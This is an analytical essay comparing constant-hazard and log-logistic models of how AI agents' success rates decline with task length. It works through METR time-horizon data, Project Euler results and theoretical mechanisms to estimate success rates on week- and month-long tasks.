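| 3 hours | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| 6 hours | 6.25% | 12.5% | 32% |
| 12 hours | 0.39% | 6.25% | 20% |

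The mixed group matches both points that Ord read from METR's plot, though no individual in it becomes more reliable as a task goes on. At three hours, 98% of the successes belong to the stronger half. Beyond that, the curve is almost a pure exponential with a half-life of 9 hours, because the mixture has only two groups and the weaker one contributes almost no successes. For the tail to stay heavier than an exponential over weeks of work, the mixture must include people with much lower hazards than the stronger half.

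The slow decline also has more mundane explanations. Failures caused by the pay scheme or a lack of expertise need not become more common in proportion to task length, so they could lower the success rate on short tasks and flatten the curve. A task has a measured length only if at least one of about four attempts succeeded, so every such task has a human success rate of at least about 25%. If the plot leaves out tasks that nobody completed, this would raise the success rate at the long end of the curve. Kwa and colleagues warn against comparing the human horizon directly with the agents'.

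Mixed ability cannot explain a flat curve for a single agent, because METR fits each agent separately, but mixed tasks can. Ord observed in a footnote that some tasks are probably easier per hour than others, and that averaging over them would produce a thicker tail than an exponential even if the agent had a constant hazard on each one. Zhao later proved that any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less can arise in this way. The success rate on a randomly chosen week-long task is an average over tasks, and that average need not follow Ord's formula, 2^(−t/h), even if every individual task does. By February 2026, Ord had changed his view, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents' hazard probably falls.

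### A test on Project Euler

Ord had asked for tests on other task suites. A year later, the mathematicians Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, fitted both curves to results from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by combining insight with programming. Each problem has a single numerical answer, and the site records how long after publication each user first submits it, which provides a human time for every problem.

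The data cover 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026. MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics, collected 3,840 attempts at these problems by 26 configurations. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, sometimes inside a program that lets it retry or split up the problem. For human time, Holmes and Schmitt used the geometric mean of the five fastest solvers' times, because slower entries often belong to people who started hours or days after publication.

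To fit the exponential, they took the 22 configurations with at least 24 problems, sorted each configuration's problems by human time, divided them into six bins of equal size and averaged the success rate in each. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of success against human time, forcing it through 100% at zero. R², the share of the variation between bins that the line accounts for, had a median of 0.92 and ranged from 0.472 for GPT-5.1 to 0.994 for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. When they did not force the line through 100%, 18 of the 22 fits started between 85% and 115%, close to the 100% that a constant hazard requires.

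They fitted METR's logistic curve to the same problems. For GPT-5.4, the exponential gave a half-life of 4.07 hours and the logistic gave a 50% horizon of 4.28 hours. The table shows GPT-5.4 and five other configurations, with the slope β calculated from the two logistic horizons.

| Model | R² of exponential | Half-life (h) | Logistic 50% horizon (h) | Logistic 80% horizon (h) | 80%/50% ratio | β |
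|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.994 | 4.07 | 4.28 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.868 | 2.95 | 3.38 | 1.27 | 0.38 | 1.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.954 | 3.23 | 2.57 | 1.30 | 0.51 | 2.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.906 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 1.54 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.971 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 2.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.650 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 1.56 |

GPT-5.4's ratio of 0.32 is almost exactly what Ord predicted. Holmes and Schmitt list both horizons for 18 other configurations, all with higher ratios (median about 0.49). METR's suites give lower ratios than Ord predicted. Claude Opus 4.6 has a β of 1.42 on Project Euler and 0.61 in Zhao's refit of TH1.1, which imply success rates of 4% and 20% at ten times the 50% horizon. The steepness of the decline therefore depends on the collection of tasks as well as the model, and a tail exponent estimated on one collection does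 not reliably predict the exponent on another.

Part of the difference may be that Project Euler problems are all of one kind, so each length has less of a mix of easy and hard tasks. Limits on the attempts could also steepen the curves. MathArena allowed at most 200 code runs per attempt, and many configurations had a cap on output length, so an attempt that needed more of either counted as a failure.

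Even so, the good fits are weak evidence about the tail. Holmes and Schmitt calculated R² only for the exponential and did not compare how well the two curves fit the same attempts. Six points that fall steadily will often lie near a straight line, and the result also depends on the number of bins. GPT-5.4's half-life was 3.76 hours with five bins and 5.01 hours with eight, and its R² fell below 0.9 with seven or eight. Holmes and Schmitt call the support for a constant hazard mild and note that Project Euler is not an ideal test of it, because solving a problem usually depends on finding one mathematical idea, after which there isn't much left to get wrong.

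They also dropped every bin with no successes, because zero has no logarithm. The fit is therefore unlikely to detect a curve that falls faster than an exponential, because a very steep decline would show up in those bins. With eight problems in a bin and four attempts at each, an agent with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 32 attempts about 72% of the time, and the bin would be dropped.

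The human times are uncertain as well. GPT-5.4's logistic horizon was 2.68 hours when Holmes and Schmitt used only the fastest solver for each problem, and 107 hours when they used the fastest fifty. They think some of the fastest solvers may have had help from AI.

Finally, only 3 or 4 of the 50 problems took people longer than the 50% horizons of the three strongest models. At about eight and a half hours, twice GPT-5.4's logistic horizon, the fitted exponential gives a 23% success rate and the logistic curve gives 30%. Three or four problems, with perhaps four attempts at each, are far too few to tell those rates apart.

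## How far apart the two curves are at a week and a month

Both curves start from a horizon of h = 12 hours, rounded from METR's March 2026 figure of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The log-logistic curve also needs a slope, β. A slope of β = 1 is close to the fits for many 2025 models, and β = 0.6 is close to Zhao's refit for Opus 4.6, though later refits change that model's slope considerably. The week and month percentages below are calculated from these inputs, not measured.

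### The calculation for a twelve-hour horizon

With a 12-hour horizon, a 40-hour working week is 40/12 = 3.33 horizons long. The constant-hazard curve predicts a success rate of 2^(−3.33), or 9.9%. The log-logistic curve with β = 1 gives 1/(1 + 3.33), or 23%. With β = 0.6, it gives 1/(1 + 3.33^0.6) = 1/(1 + 2.06), or 33%.

A working month of 167 hours is 13.9 horizons. The constant-hazard curve gives a success rate of 2^(−13.9), or 0.0065%, about one success in 15,500 attempts. The log-logistic curve gives 1/14.9, or 6.7%, with β = 1, and 1/(1 + 4.85), or 17%, with β = 0.6. The table also includes the same calculation for an agent with a one-hour horizon, about that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

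| Horizon | Task length | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 1 | Log-logistic, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 40 hours | 9.9% | 23% | 33% |
| 12 hours | 167 hours | 0.0065% | 6.7% | 17% |
| 1 hour | 40 hours | 1 in a trillion | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| 1 hour | 167 hours | 1 in 10^50 | 0.6% | 4.4% |

For the twelve-hour agent, the log-logistic curves are two to three times higher than the constant-hazard curve at a week and 1,000 to 2,600 times higher at a month. For the one-hour agent, the log-logistic curves are tens of billions of times higher at a week.

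For a given β, the gap between the two curves depends only on x = t/h, the task length in horizons. The log-logistic success rate is 2^x/(1 + x^β) times the constant-hazard one. For β = 1 this factor is 1.3 at two horizons, 5 at five, 93 at ten and about 50,000 at twenty. The thousandfold gap at a month therefore applies to agents with horizons of about twelve hours. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, a month is only 4.2 horizons, and the three curves give 5.5%, 19% and 30%.

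An error in the horizon also affects the two curves very differently. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and says she doesn't take the twelve-hour figure literally. Her interval gives the following success rates on a month-long task.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 1 | Log-logistic, β = 0.6 |
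|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 1 in 3 billion | 3.1% | 11% |
| 12 hours | 1 in 15,500 | 6.7% | 17% |
| 66 hours | 17% | 28% | 36% |

Across the interval, the log-logistic success rate for β = 1 changes by a factor of nine, and the constant-hazard success rate changes by a factor of about 500 million. The two rates are close at the top of the interval.

This makes 0.0065% a poor forecast even for someone who is sure that the hazard is constant. If we read the interval as a probability, there is a 2.5% chance that the horizon is 66 hours or more. That chance contributes at least 0.025 × 17%, or 0.43%, to the expected success rate on a month-long task, which is more than sixty times the figure from the central estimate. Most of the expected success therefore comes from the possibility that the agent is much better than METR's central estimate.

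### The curves cross at the horizon

Both curves pass through 50% at t = h. For β = 1, the log-logistic success rate is 1/(1 + x) and the exponential rate is 1/2^x, where x = t/h. The log-logistic rate is lower for x between 0 and 1, where 1 + x is larger than 2^x. It is higher beyond x = 1, where 2^x is larger by a growing margin. The same ordering holds for every β below 1, a range that includes nearly all the slopes fitted to METR's data.

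The curve that predicts a higher success rate on month-long tasks predicts a lower one on one-hour tasks. With h = 12 hours, the success rate on a one-hour task is 94% under a constant hazard, 92% for β = 1 and 82% for β = 0.6. In the same order, the 80% horizons are 3.9 hours, 3 hours and 71 minutes, and the 99% horizons are about 10 minutes, 7 minutes and 20 seconds.

An agent would therefore be more useful for routine one-hour jobs if the constant-hazard curve is right, and more likely to succeed occasionally on a month-long project if β is small. The curves' predictions at high success rates aren't much easier to check than their predictions for long tasks. Kwa and colleagues considered their dataset too small to measure horizons confidently at success rates such as 95%.

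If the slope β exceeds 1.39, the log-logistic curve falls below the constant-hazard curve just past the horizon and rises above it only at longer task lengths, which increase with β. The threshold is 1.39 because the local exponent at the horizon is β/2 for the log-logistic curve and ln 2, or 0.69, for the constant-hazard curve. Five of the six configurations tabulated from the Project Euler problems had slopes above 1.39. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, with β = 2.03, the log-logistic curve is below the constant-hazard curve for tasks between 1 and about 4.5 times the horizon, and above it for longer tasks.

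### Agreement on the measured tasks doesn't settle the month

A log-logistic curve with β = 1.22 has the same ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons as a constant-hazard curve, so the two curves can agree at both horizons. With h = 12 hours, both give 80% success at 3.9 hours and 50% at 12 hours.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 1.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| 3.9 hours | 80.0% | 80.0% |
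| 8 hours | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| 12 hours | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 16 hours | 39.7% | 41.3% |
| 30 hours | 17.7% | 24.6% |
| 40 hours | 9.9% | 18.6% |
| 167 hours | 0.0065% | 3.8% |

Between one hour and 16 hours, the curves differ by at most two percentage points, but at a month the log-logistic success rate is about 600 times higher. An evaluator who published only the two usual horizons would report the same numbers for both agents.

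The longest tasks in TH1.1 would help a little in distinguishing the two curves, which are seven percentage points apart at 30 hours. METR would need about 140 tasks of that length, with one run each, to make that difference twice the standard error, and TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Extra runs on the same tasks would add much less, because an agent tends to pass or fail a given task consistently. In its March note, METR described the right-hand tail as "not meaningfully constrained" by the data.

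A direct test at a month would need fewer tasks but more human work. If the log-logistic curve in the table were correct, 77 month-long tasks would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Under the constant-hazard curve, that chance would be about 0.5%. Timing one person on each task would take nearly 13,000 hours, about five times the human work behind the 2025 study.

The choice of curve family also matters much more than the choice of slope. At a month, raising β from 0.6 to 1.22 lowers the log-logistic success rate from 17% to 3.8%, a factor of about 4.5. Matching the constant-hazard rate would require β = 3.66, far above any slope anyone has fitted to METR's data. An agent with that slope and a 50% horizon of twelve hours would have an 80% horizon of more than eight hours, while METR's fit for Opus 4.6 gives an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

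The true tail may be steeper than β = 0.6 suggests. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI agents. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. A single slope averages over the flat stretch, so it tends to understate how fast success falls among tasks of several hours. Judging from the range above, correcting for this would lower the month figure by a single-digit factor, but it wouldn't by itself turn the power law into an exponential.

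### One month against four weeks

Ord's curve came from the idea that an agent has to get both Monday's and Tuesday's work right. The log-logistic curve breaks this rule by a wide margin at a month. With h = 12 hours and β = 1, it predicts a 7.0% success rate on a month-long task of 160 hours (four 40-hour weeks). It predicts 23% on a week-long task, so four independent week-long tasks would all succeed only 0.28% of the time. The month-long task is therefore 25 times as likely to succeed as the four week-long tasks together.

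Dividing the success rate at two weeks by the rate at one week gives the implied chance of getting through the second week after getting through the first. The same division works for the later weeks.

| | Constant hazard | β = 1 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 9.9% | 23% | 33% |
| Week 2, given week 1 | 9.9% | 57% | 74% |
| Week 3, given weeks 1 and 2 | 9.9% | 70% | 83% |
| Week 4, given weeks 1 to 3 | 9.9% | 77% | 87% |
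| One 160-hour task | 0.0097% | 7.0% | 17% |
| Four independent 40-hour tasks | 0.0097% | 0.28% | 1.1% |

The log-logistic figure for a month is plausible only if there is some reason for week four to be three times as likely to go well as week one.

One explanation is that the weeks of a single project resemble each other. Getting through the first week shows that the project suits the agent, and the second week is probably similar. If the resemblance were perfect, an agent that could do one week could do all four, and the success rate at a month would also be 23%, so a rate of 7% requires only partial resemblance. For example, suppose the agent has a 91% chance of getting through each week on a tenth of all projects and a 16% chance on the rest. Its average success rate is then 23% on single weeks and 7% on four-week projects, even though the hazard is constant within each project.

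*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spring 2026) supports this reading. It argues that a 50% success rate mostly reflects some tasks being harder for the AI than others, and much less the AI failing at random on a given task.

Another explanation is that the risk of failure falls during a run because the agent can repair its mistakes. The same Redwood post describes agents that first write tests and then keep revising their program against them, so an early bad decision delays the project without ruining it. This works when the result is easy to check, but less well for a research direction that turns out to be wrong in week three.

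Long tasks may also be easier per hour than short ones. Kwa and colleagues chose a month as their milestone partly because new employees finish onboarding and start to be productive at around that point. If a newcomer spends much of that month reading unfamiliar code and documents, which an agent does quickly, then the month contains fewer hours in which the agent is likely to go wrong. This effect would come from measuring length in human time, but it would still raise the success rate.

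However, dependencies between the parts of a long project make a month harder than four unrelated weeks. A fault introduced in week one may surface only when the parts come together in week four. The 7% figure can be right only if these dependencies matter less than the combined effects of the similarity between weeks, the repairs and the easy hours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, has data for a version of this test on shorter tasks. It estimates the share of real internal research tasks that agents completed on their own, grouped by how long the work would take a person. In October, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. If each longer task were two independent shorter ones, agents would have completed 0.46², or 21%, of the longer tasks. In March the two figures were 23% and 13%, and squaring would have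 given 5%.

| | 2 to 4 hours | 4 to 8 hours | Squaring rule | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 5% | 1.0 |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 21% | 0.66 |

The last column gives the slope implied by the change in the odds, assuming the typical task in the second group is twice as long as in the first. Both slopes fall within the range that Zhao fitted to METR's suites. As in those fits, the slope became flatter as the agents improved.

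This is better evidence against the squaring rule than against a constant hazard on each task. OpenAI's tasks are very mixed, with success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If monitoring makes up a larger share of the longer group, that alone would flatten the decline. Errors in the time estimates also flatten it. METR found that only about 80% of its expert estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and errors of that size would put many tasks in the wrong group when the groups differ by a factor of two.

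### From success rates to calendar time

The choice of curve also affects how soon agents could complete month-long tasks. Suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, roughly the pace since 2024, while β stays fixed. The success rate on a 167-hour task would then rise as follows.

| Months after March 2026 | Horizon | Constant hazard | β = 1 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
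| 0 | 12 hours | 0.0065% | 6.7% | 17% |
| 4 | 24 hours | 0.8% | 13% | 24% |
| 8 | 48 hours | 9% | 22% | 32% |
| 12 | 96 hours | 30% | 37% | 42% |
| 16 | 192 hours | 55% | 53% | 52% |

All three columns reach 50% about 15 months after the start, because that is when the 50% horizon reaches a month. Under a constant hazard, success on month-long tasks rises suddenly, from negligible in March 2026 to better than even by the summer of 2027. Under a power law, some month-long tasks already succeed, and reliability improves slowly.

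Under the log-logistic curve, the odds of success are (h/t)^β, so multiplying them by k requires the horizon h to grow by a factor of k^(1/β). Raising the success rate from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by nine. If β = 1, the horizon must grow ninefold, which is 3.17 doublings and takes 12.7 months. If β = 0.6, it takes 21 months. Under a constant hazard, the horizon needs to grow only by a factor of ln 0.1/ln 0.5, or 3.3, which takes 6.9 months.

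In 2025, Ord calculated the lag between 50% success and higher levels the same way, with horizons doubling every seven months. The table lists his rounded lags beside those for a four-month doubling time.

| Rise in success at a fixed task length | Ord, 7-month doubling | Constant hazard, 4-month | β = 1, 4-month | β = 0.6, 4-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | – | 6.9 months | 12.7 months | 21 months |
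| 50% to 80% | 1 year | 6.5 months | 8 months | 13 months |
| 50% to 90% | 2 years | 11 months | 13 months | 21 months |
| 50% to 99% | 4 years | 24 months | 27 months | 44 months |
| 50% to 99.9% | 6 years | 38 months | 40 months | 66 months |

With a constant hazard, the faster pace cuts Ord's lags almost in half. With β = 1, the lags are only slightly longer at high success rates, because in both cases the failure rate on short tasks is proportional to their length. With β = 0.6, the flatter slope cancels nearly all of the speed-up, and the lags are close to those Ord published. This is because the lag depends on the doubling time divided by β, and four months divided by 0.6 is 6.7 months.

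These lags are based on a slope that stays constant as the horizon grows. If slopes keep flattening, as they did in Zhao's fits, the 80% horizon will grow more slowly than the 50% horizon and the lags will lengthen.

### What the 2026 forecasts refer to

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, projects that in 2026 AI systems could become capable of tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 of tasks that take weeks. The projection is based on the trend in the length of tasks that models can "reliably complete". A footnote explains that METR measures this at 50% reliability and that the trend line looks the same at 80%.

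The forecast is therefore for a 50% success rate. From 12 hours in March 2026, a four-month doubling brings the 50% horizon to two working weeks, or 80 hours, early in February 2027. An 80% success rate on the same tasks would follow in late August 2027 under a constant hazard, in early October 2027 for β = 1 and in March 2028 for β = 0.6. As the footnote says, the 80% line has had about the same slope as the 50% line, but it is lower by an amount that depends on β. With a logistic slope like the one fitted to Opus 4.6, a forecast of weeks in 2027 holds at 50% but not at 80%.

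Anthropic's projection for 2026 seems to have held. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that METR's November update found recent models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length was doubling every 3.6 months. The four-month extrapolation from March puts the 40-hour horizon in October. If the reported week is a 50% horizon, like METR's headline figures, an agent at that level would succeed on a month-long task 5.5% of the time under a constant hazard, and 19% or 30% of the time on the two log-logistic curves. The gap for month-long tasks has then shrunk to a factor of between three and six, but it is again a thousandfold for tasks of about 14 weeks.

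Redwood Research expects that by the end of 2026, AIs will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon more like hours or days than months. This is inconsistent with a constant hazard, which fixes the 90% horizon at 0.152 of the 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of two working years, or 4,000 hours, would then come with a 90% horizon of about 600 hours, or more than three and a half months. A log-logistic curve with the same 50% horizon needs β = ln 9/ln 100, or 0.48, to have a 90% horizon of one working week. A 90% horizon of hours would need an even flatter curve.

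With those numbers, a month is far below the horizon, so the constant-hazard curve now gives the higher success rate on month-long tasks, 97% compared with 82% for the log-logistic curve. Redwood Research's estimate is for one favourable kind of work, on which it put horizons at around 20 times those on METR's suite. That factor alone would raise a 12-hour horizon to 240 hours and make a month-long task more likely than not to succeed on either curve.

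Horizons seem to be shorter on everyday research work than on METR's suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that horizons inside these companies are much shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, and that the difference is growing. His main comparison is at 80% success, where a flat slope makes horizons especially short.

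OpenAI's October figures allow a rough estimate for long tasks. If the typical tasks in its two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the log-logistic curve through both points has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and gives a success rate of 13% at a week and 5% at a month. A constant-hazard curve through the second point, the more generous choice, has a half-life of 3.7 hours and gives 0.06% at a week and less than one in ten trillion at a month. Both calculations extrapolate from two data points to tasks at least seven times longer, so neither gives a reliable estimate of the real rate. A few dozen week-long tasks of this ordinary kind would distinguish the two curves.

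## 2025: mechanisms that would produce a power-law tail

A logistic curve that fits tasks of up to 30 hours is a guide to month-long tasks only if something about tasks and agents makes the curve keep its shape at longer lengths. In 2025, Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, proposed that a task is as hard as its hardest part, and Toby Ord suggested in a footnote that tasks of equal length may differ in their risk of failure per hour. Either idea can yield exactly the log-logistic curve with β = 1, but they can have very different implications for a particular month-long task.

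### The hardest subtask

Hilton wrote *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* in response to Ord's constant-hazard essay. Hilton had started his thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong on 1 May 2025, and Ord's essay came out later that month. Ord replied there before he posted *How Well Does RL Scale?* in October.

Hilton starts from the idea that a longer task has more subtasks and is therefore more likely to contain a particularly hard one. He models this by drawing n_T random numbers for the difficulties of the task's subtasks and n_M for the agent's skill. All the numbers come from the same distribution, which can be any fixed distribution, such as numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent completes the task if its largest number is higher than the task's largest number.

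The success probability follows by symmetry. All n_M + n_T numbers come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and n_M of them belong to the agent:

S = n_M/(n_M + n_T)

If n_T is proportional to task length t, and h is the length at which n_T equals n_M, this becomes S(t) = 1/(1 + t/h), which is the log-logistic curve with β = 1, whatever distribution the numbers come from. The model therefore explains why the curve should be logistic in log task length and, like Ord's model, leaves only one parameter to fit. The slopes Hilton got from METR's code are fairly close to the predicted value of 1, and most are a little below it.

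The name refers to the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for contests such as chess games. Each competitor has a positive score, and the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two scores. Ord described it as a draw from a hat, in which each side puts in as many tickets as its score and the side whose ticket is drawn wins. Here the agent's score is its horizon, h, and the task's score is its length, t. If the task is half as long as the agent's horizon, the agent has twice the task's score and succeeds two times in three. Hilton borrowed the version with random numbers from a paper on the board game Hex, where an agent with twice its opponent's computing power also won about two-thirds of the games.

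The model also explains the falling hazard of the log-logistic curve. Suppose each subtask represents one hour of work, so that an agent with a 12-hour horizon draws 12 numbers. If the agent has passed every subtask so far, the next one stops it only if that subtask's number is the largest drawn so far, including the agent's own. The chance of this is 1 in 13 for the first subtask, 1 in 52 for the fortieth and 1 in 179 for the 167th. The hazard falls because a long run of successes means the agent's best number is probably high, even though the subtasks don't get easier and the agent doesn't learn.

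### Noisy task lengths

Hilton attributed slopes a little below 1 to errors in measuring task length. If human time is only a noisy measure of n_T, some short tasks are recorded as long, which raises the success rate at the long end, and some long tasks are recorded as short, which lowers it at the short end. Both effects flatten the fitted curve.

The errors are large enough to lower the fitted slope noticeably. Alexander Barry, a LessWrong commenter who has worked with METR's run data, recalls being told that only about 60% of the estimated lengths were within a factor of three of the measured human times. If every length in a suite were an estimate this inaccurate, a true slope of 1 would be fitted as roughly 0.7. In TH1.1, 29% of the tasks have estimated lengths, so the fitted slope would be nearer 0.9. That could explain much of the shortfall in Hilton's table, but not the 0.61 that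 Zhao later fitted to Claude Opus 4.6. However, most tasks of eight hours or more have estimated lengths, so the flattening is probably worst for the agents with the longest horizons.

Even a perfectly timed task could have an n_T that doesn't match its length, because work that takes people a long time can be easy for an AI system, and work that people do quickly can be hard for it. A discussion of the LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* similarly concluded that slopes would increase if the fit could account for the factors behind such differences. METR said in March 2026 that it had not yet thoroughly explored models that do this, and guessed that they would be unlikely to move its horizons outside their existing confidence intervals. That guess concerns the 50% horizon, which depends much less on the slope than the tail does.

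### Ord's reply

Ord liked having one fewer parameter but thought it odd to compare only the two highest numbers. He found it more natural for the agent to face the subtasks one by one, as a "gauntlet of challenges of varying difficulty". Each subtask i would have its own success probability p_i, drawn from a distribution that depends on the agent's skill, and the chance of completing the task would be the product of all the p_i. His own model is the special case in which all the p_i are equal. He did not know what curve the general case would produce.

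If the p_i are independent draws, the curve is again an exponential, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The success rate over all tasks with n subtasks is therefore the average p raised to the power n. For example, an agent that passes half of all subtasks 99% of the time and the other half 91% of the time has the same success curve as one that passes every subtask 95% of the time.

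Suppose an agent always completes 95% of subtasks and never completes the other 5%. A task with n subtasks contains none of the impossible ones with probability 0.95^n, which also decays exponentially in n. So making success depend only on the hardest subtask does not by itself produce a power law.

In Hilton's model, the power law arises because the agent uses the same number, its best, against every subtask in an attempt. Beating the hardest subtask means beating all of them, so the agent still has to pass every subtask, as Ord wanted. On an attempt where the agent's number is higher than 99% of subtask difficulties, each subtask carries a 1% risk of failure and the chance of success follows Ord's exponential. On other attempts the number might be higher than 90% or 99.9% of difficulties, and averaging these exponentials gives the power law. If the agent drew new numbers for every subtask,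 the hazard would be constant again.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether an agent's strength or weakness on one subtask carries over to the rest of the task. It plausibly does when the agent understands a codebase well or badly from the start, but plausibly not when failures are isolated mistakes.

Hilton noted that the constant-hazard model leaves out agents' ability to recover from small errors, and conceded that his own leaves out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one. He thought an ideal model would give longer tasks both more subtasks and harder ones. But he considered the data too noisy to fit the extra parameters, so he recommended keeping the two-parameter logistic for now. Ord had offered the constant hazard only as a baseline and expected another model to outperform it eventually.

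### Tasks that differ in risk per hour

In a footnote, Ord keeps the hazard constant within each task but lets it vary between tasks. An agent might face little risk of failure per hour when converting files to a new format and a lot when tracing an intermittent fault, even if both jobs take eight hours. The success curve is then an average over many exponentials, and its shape depends on how the rates vary.

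One choice of rates gives an exact answer. Let k be the hazard of a randomly chosen task, and let k have an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, so that its density is h e^(−hk). A task with hazard k has success probability e^(−kt). Averaging over all tasks gives

S(t) = ∫ h e^(−hk) e^(−kt) dk = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. This is Hilton's curve again, and the match is no accident. In his model, the agent's best number plays the part of k, and its effect on the hazard has exactly this exponential distribution.

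With h = 12 hours, the median task has a half-life of 12 hours, so it follows the constant-hazard curve that Ord would draw for this agent. At a month, the success rate is 0.0065% for the median task and 6.7% averaged over all tasks. The thousandfold gap between the constant-hazard and logistic curves is therefore the gap between the median task's success rate and the average.

The average is so much higher because of the tasks that suit the agent best. The table groups tasks by hazard and gives each group's success rate.

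| Task length | Safest 10% of tasks | Next 10% | Other 80% | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 95% | 85% | 40% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 85% | 58% | 11% | 23% |
| 167 hours | 53% | 12% | 0.3% | 6.7% |

At a task length of 12 hours, the safest 10% of tasks account for about 20% of all successes. At a month, they account for about 80% of successes, while the riskiest 80% of tasks account for less than 4%.

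*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) had already worked out this process in a different setting. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have a longer expected future the longer they have already lasted, so a book in print for three centuries is likely to outlast one in print for three years. People often explain the effect by things growing more robust with age. Ord showed that it also appears in a population whose members have different constant hazards, for the same reason that a group of people of mixed ability can have a flat success curve. For example, a mixture of radioactive isotopes shows the effect, although no single isotope does.

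Ord's calculation assumes the hazard is uniformly distributed between zero and a maximum K, which gives S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt). For long times the numerator approaches 1 and S(t) falls as 1/t, the same exponent as in the exponential mixture. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, it predicts 19% success at a week and 4.5% at a month, compared with 23% and 6.7% for the exponential mixture. The exponents agree because the success rate at long times depends almost entirely on the density of tasks at zero hazard, and is approximately that density divided by t.

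That makes the tail depend on the tasks we know least about. Ord pointed out that the hazards must come arbitrarily close to zero for the power law to last. If every task has some minimum hazard above zero, the curve eventually becomes exponential. He also warned against estimating extreme percentiles from such distributions, because a new phenomenon could cut off the tail at a point far beyond the data.

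Some direct evidence suggests that tasks differ in the way the mixture requires. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk about METR's data, Ududec found that the errors left after the logistic fit were correlated within groups of models and within groups of tasks. He then modeled success as a product of step probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it, and let the accumulated risk grow as a power of task length. This removed the correlation within groups of models but not within groups of tasks, and he did not know why. Groups of tasks that are consistently easier or harder than their length suggests would produce the remaining correlation.

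### When the hazard changes within a task

The hazard within each task need not be constant. Ord also found a power-law tail when hazards rise or fall as a power of time and only their scale varies from one object to another. If the scale has an exponential distribution, the curve is exactly log-logistic, and a hazard proportional to t^b within each task gives β = b + 1.

The average success rate could therefore follow a power law even if the hazard grew throughout a project, as it would if early mistakes kept surfacing later. If the hazard grows in proportion to time, β is 2 and the 12-hour agent succeeds on 0.5% of month-long tasks, about eighty times the rate under a constant hazard. The tail stops being heavy only if the hazard grows exponentially, as people's risk of death does in old age.

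Under this reading, slopes below 1 on METR's suites would mean that the hazard falls within tasks, and the slopes of 1.2 to 2.5 on Project Euler would mean that it rises. Noisy task lengths could explain the slopes below 1 but not those above 1, because noise only flattens a curve. Neither a mixture of constant hazards nor Hilton's model can produce a β above 1.

The slope also isn't enough to identify the mechanism. Ord describes Nassim Taleb's idea that an object's robustness drifts up and down at random, and the object fails when its robustness falls below a threshold. For an agent whose project repeatedly gets into and out of trouble, this would give a tail exponent of 1/2, not far from the 0.61 for Opus 4.6. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) surveys the many derivations of the Bradley–Terry formula, including arguments from entropy and from the psychology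 of choice. A good logistic fit is compatible with all of these.

### What each mechanism implies for a month-long task

In Hilton's model, an agent succeeds at a month-long task if it can do the hardest subtask, because it can then do all the others. The routine hours don't affect the result. If a person took over the hardest subtask, the 12-hour agent's success rate would rise only from 6.7% to 13%, because a month of work usually contains other subtasks nearly as hard. To reach 50%, the person would have to take over the nine hardest.

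In the mixture, a minority of month-long tasks are easy for the agent from beginning to end, and the agent is almost certain to fail the rest because it could go wrong at nearly any point.

The two can give the same average and still differ greatly on individual tasks. Hilton did not specify which numbers change when an agent retries a task. The table uses the natural reading, that the task keeps its subtasks while the agent makes new random draws.

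| 167-hour tasks, 12-hour horizon | Hardest subtask | Mixture of constant hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Median task | 4.9% | 0.0065% |
| Task at the 90th percentile of ease | 15% | 23% |
| Task at the 99th percentile of ease | 28% | 87% |
| At least one success in ten runs on the median task | 39% | 0.06% |

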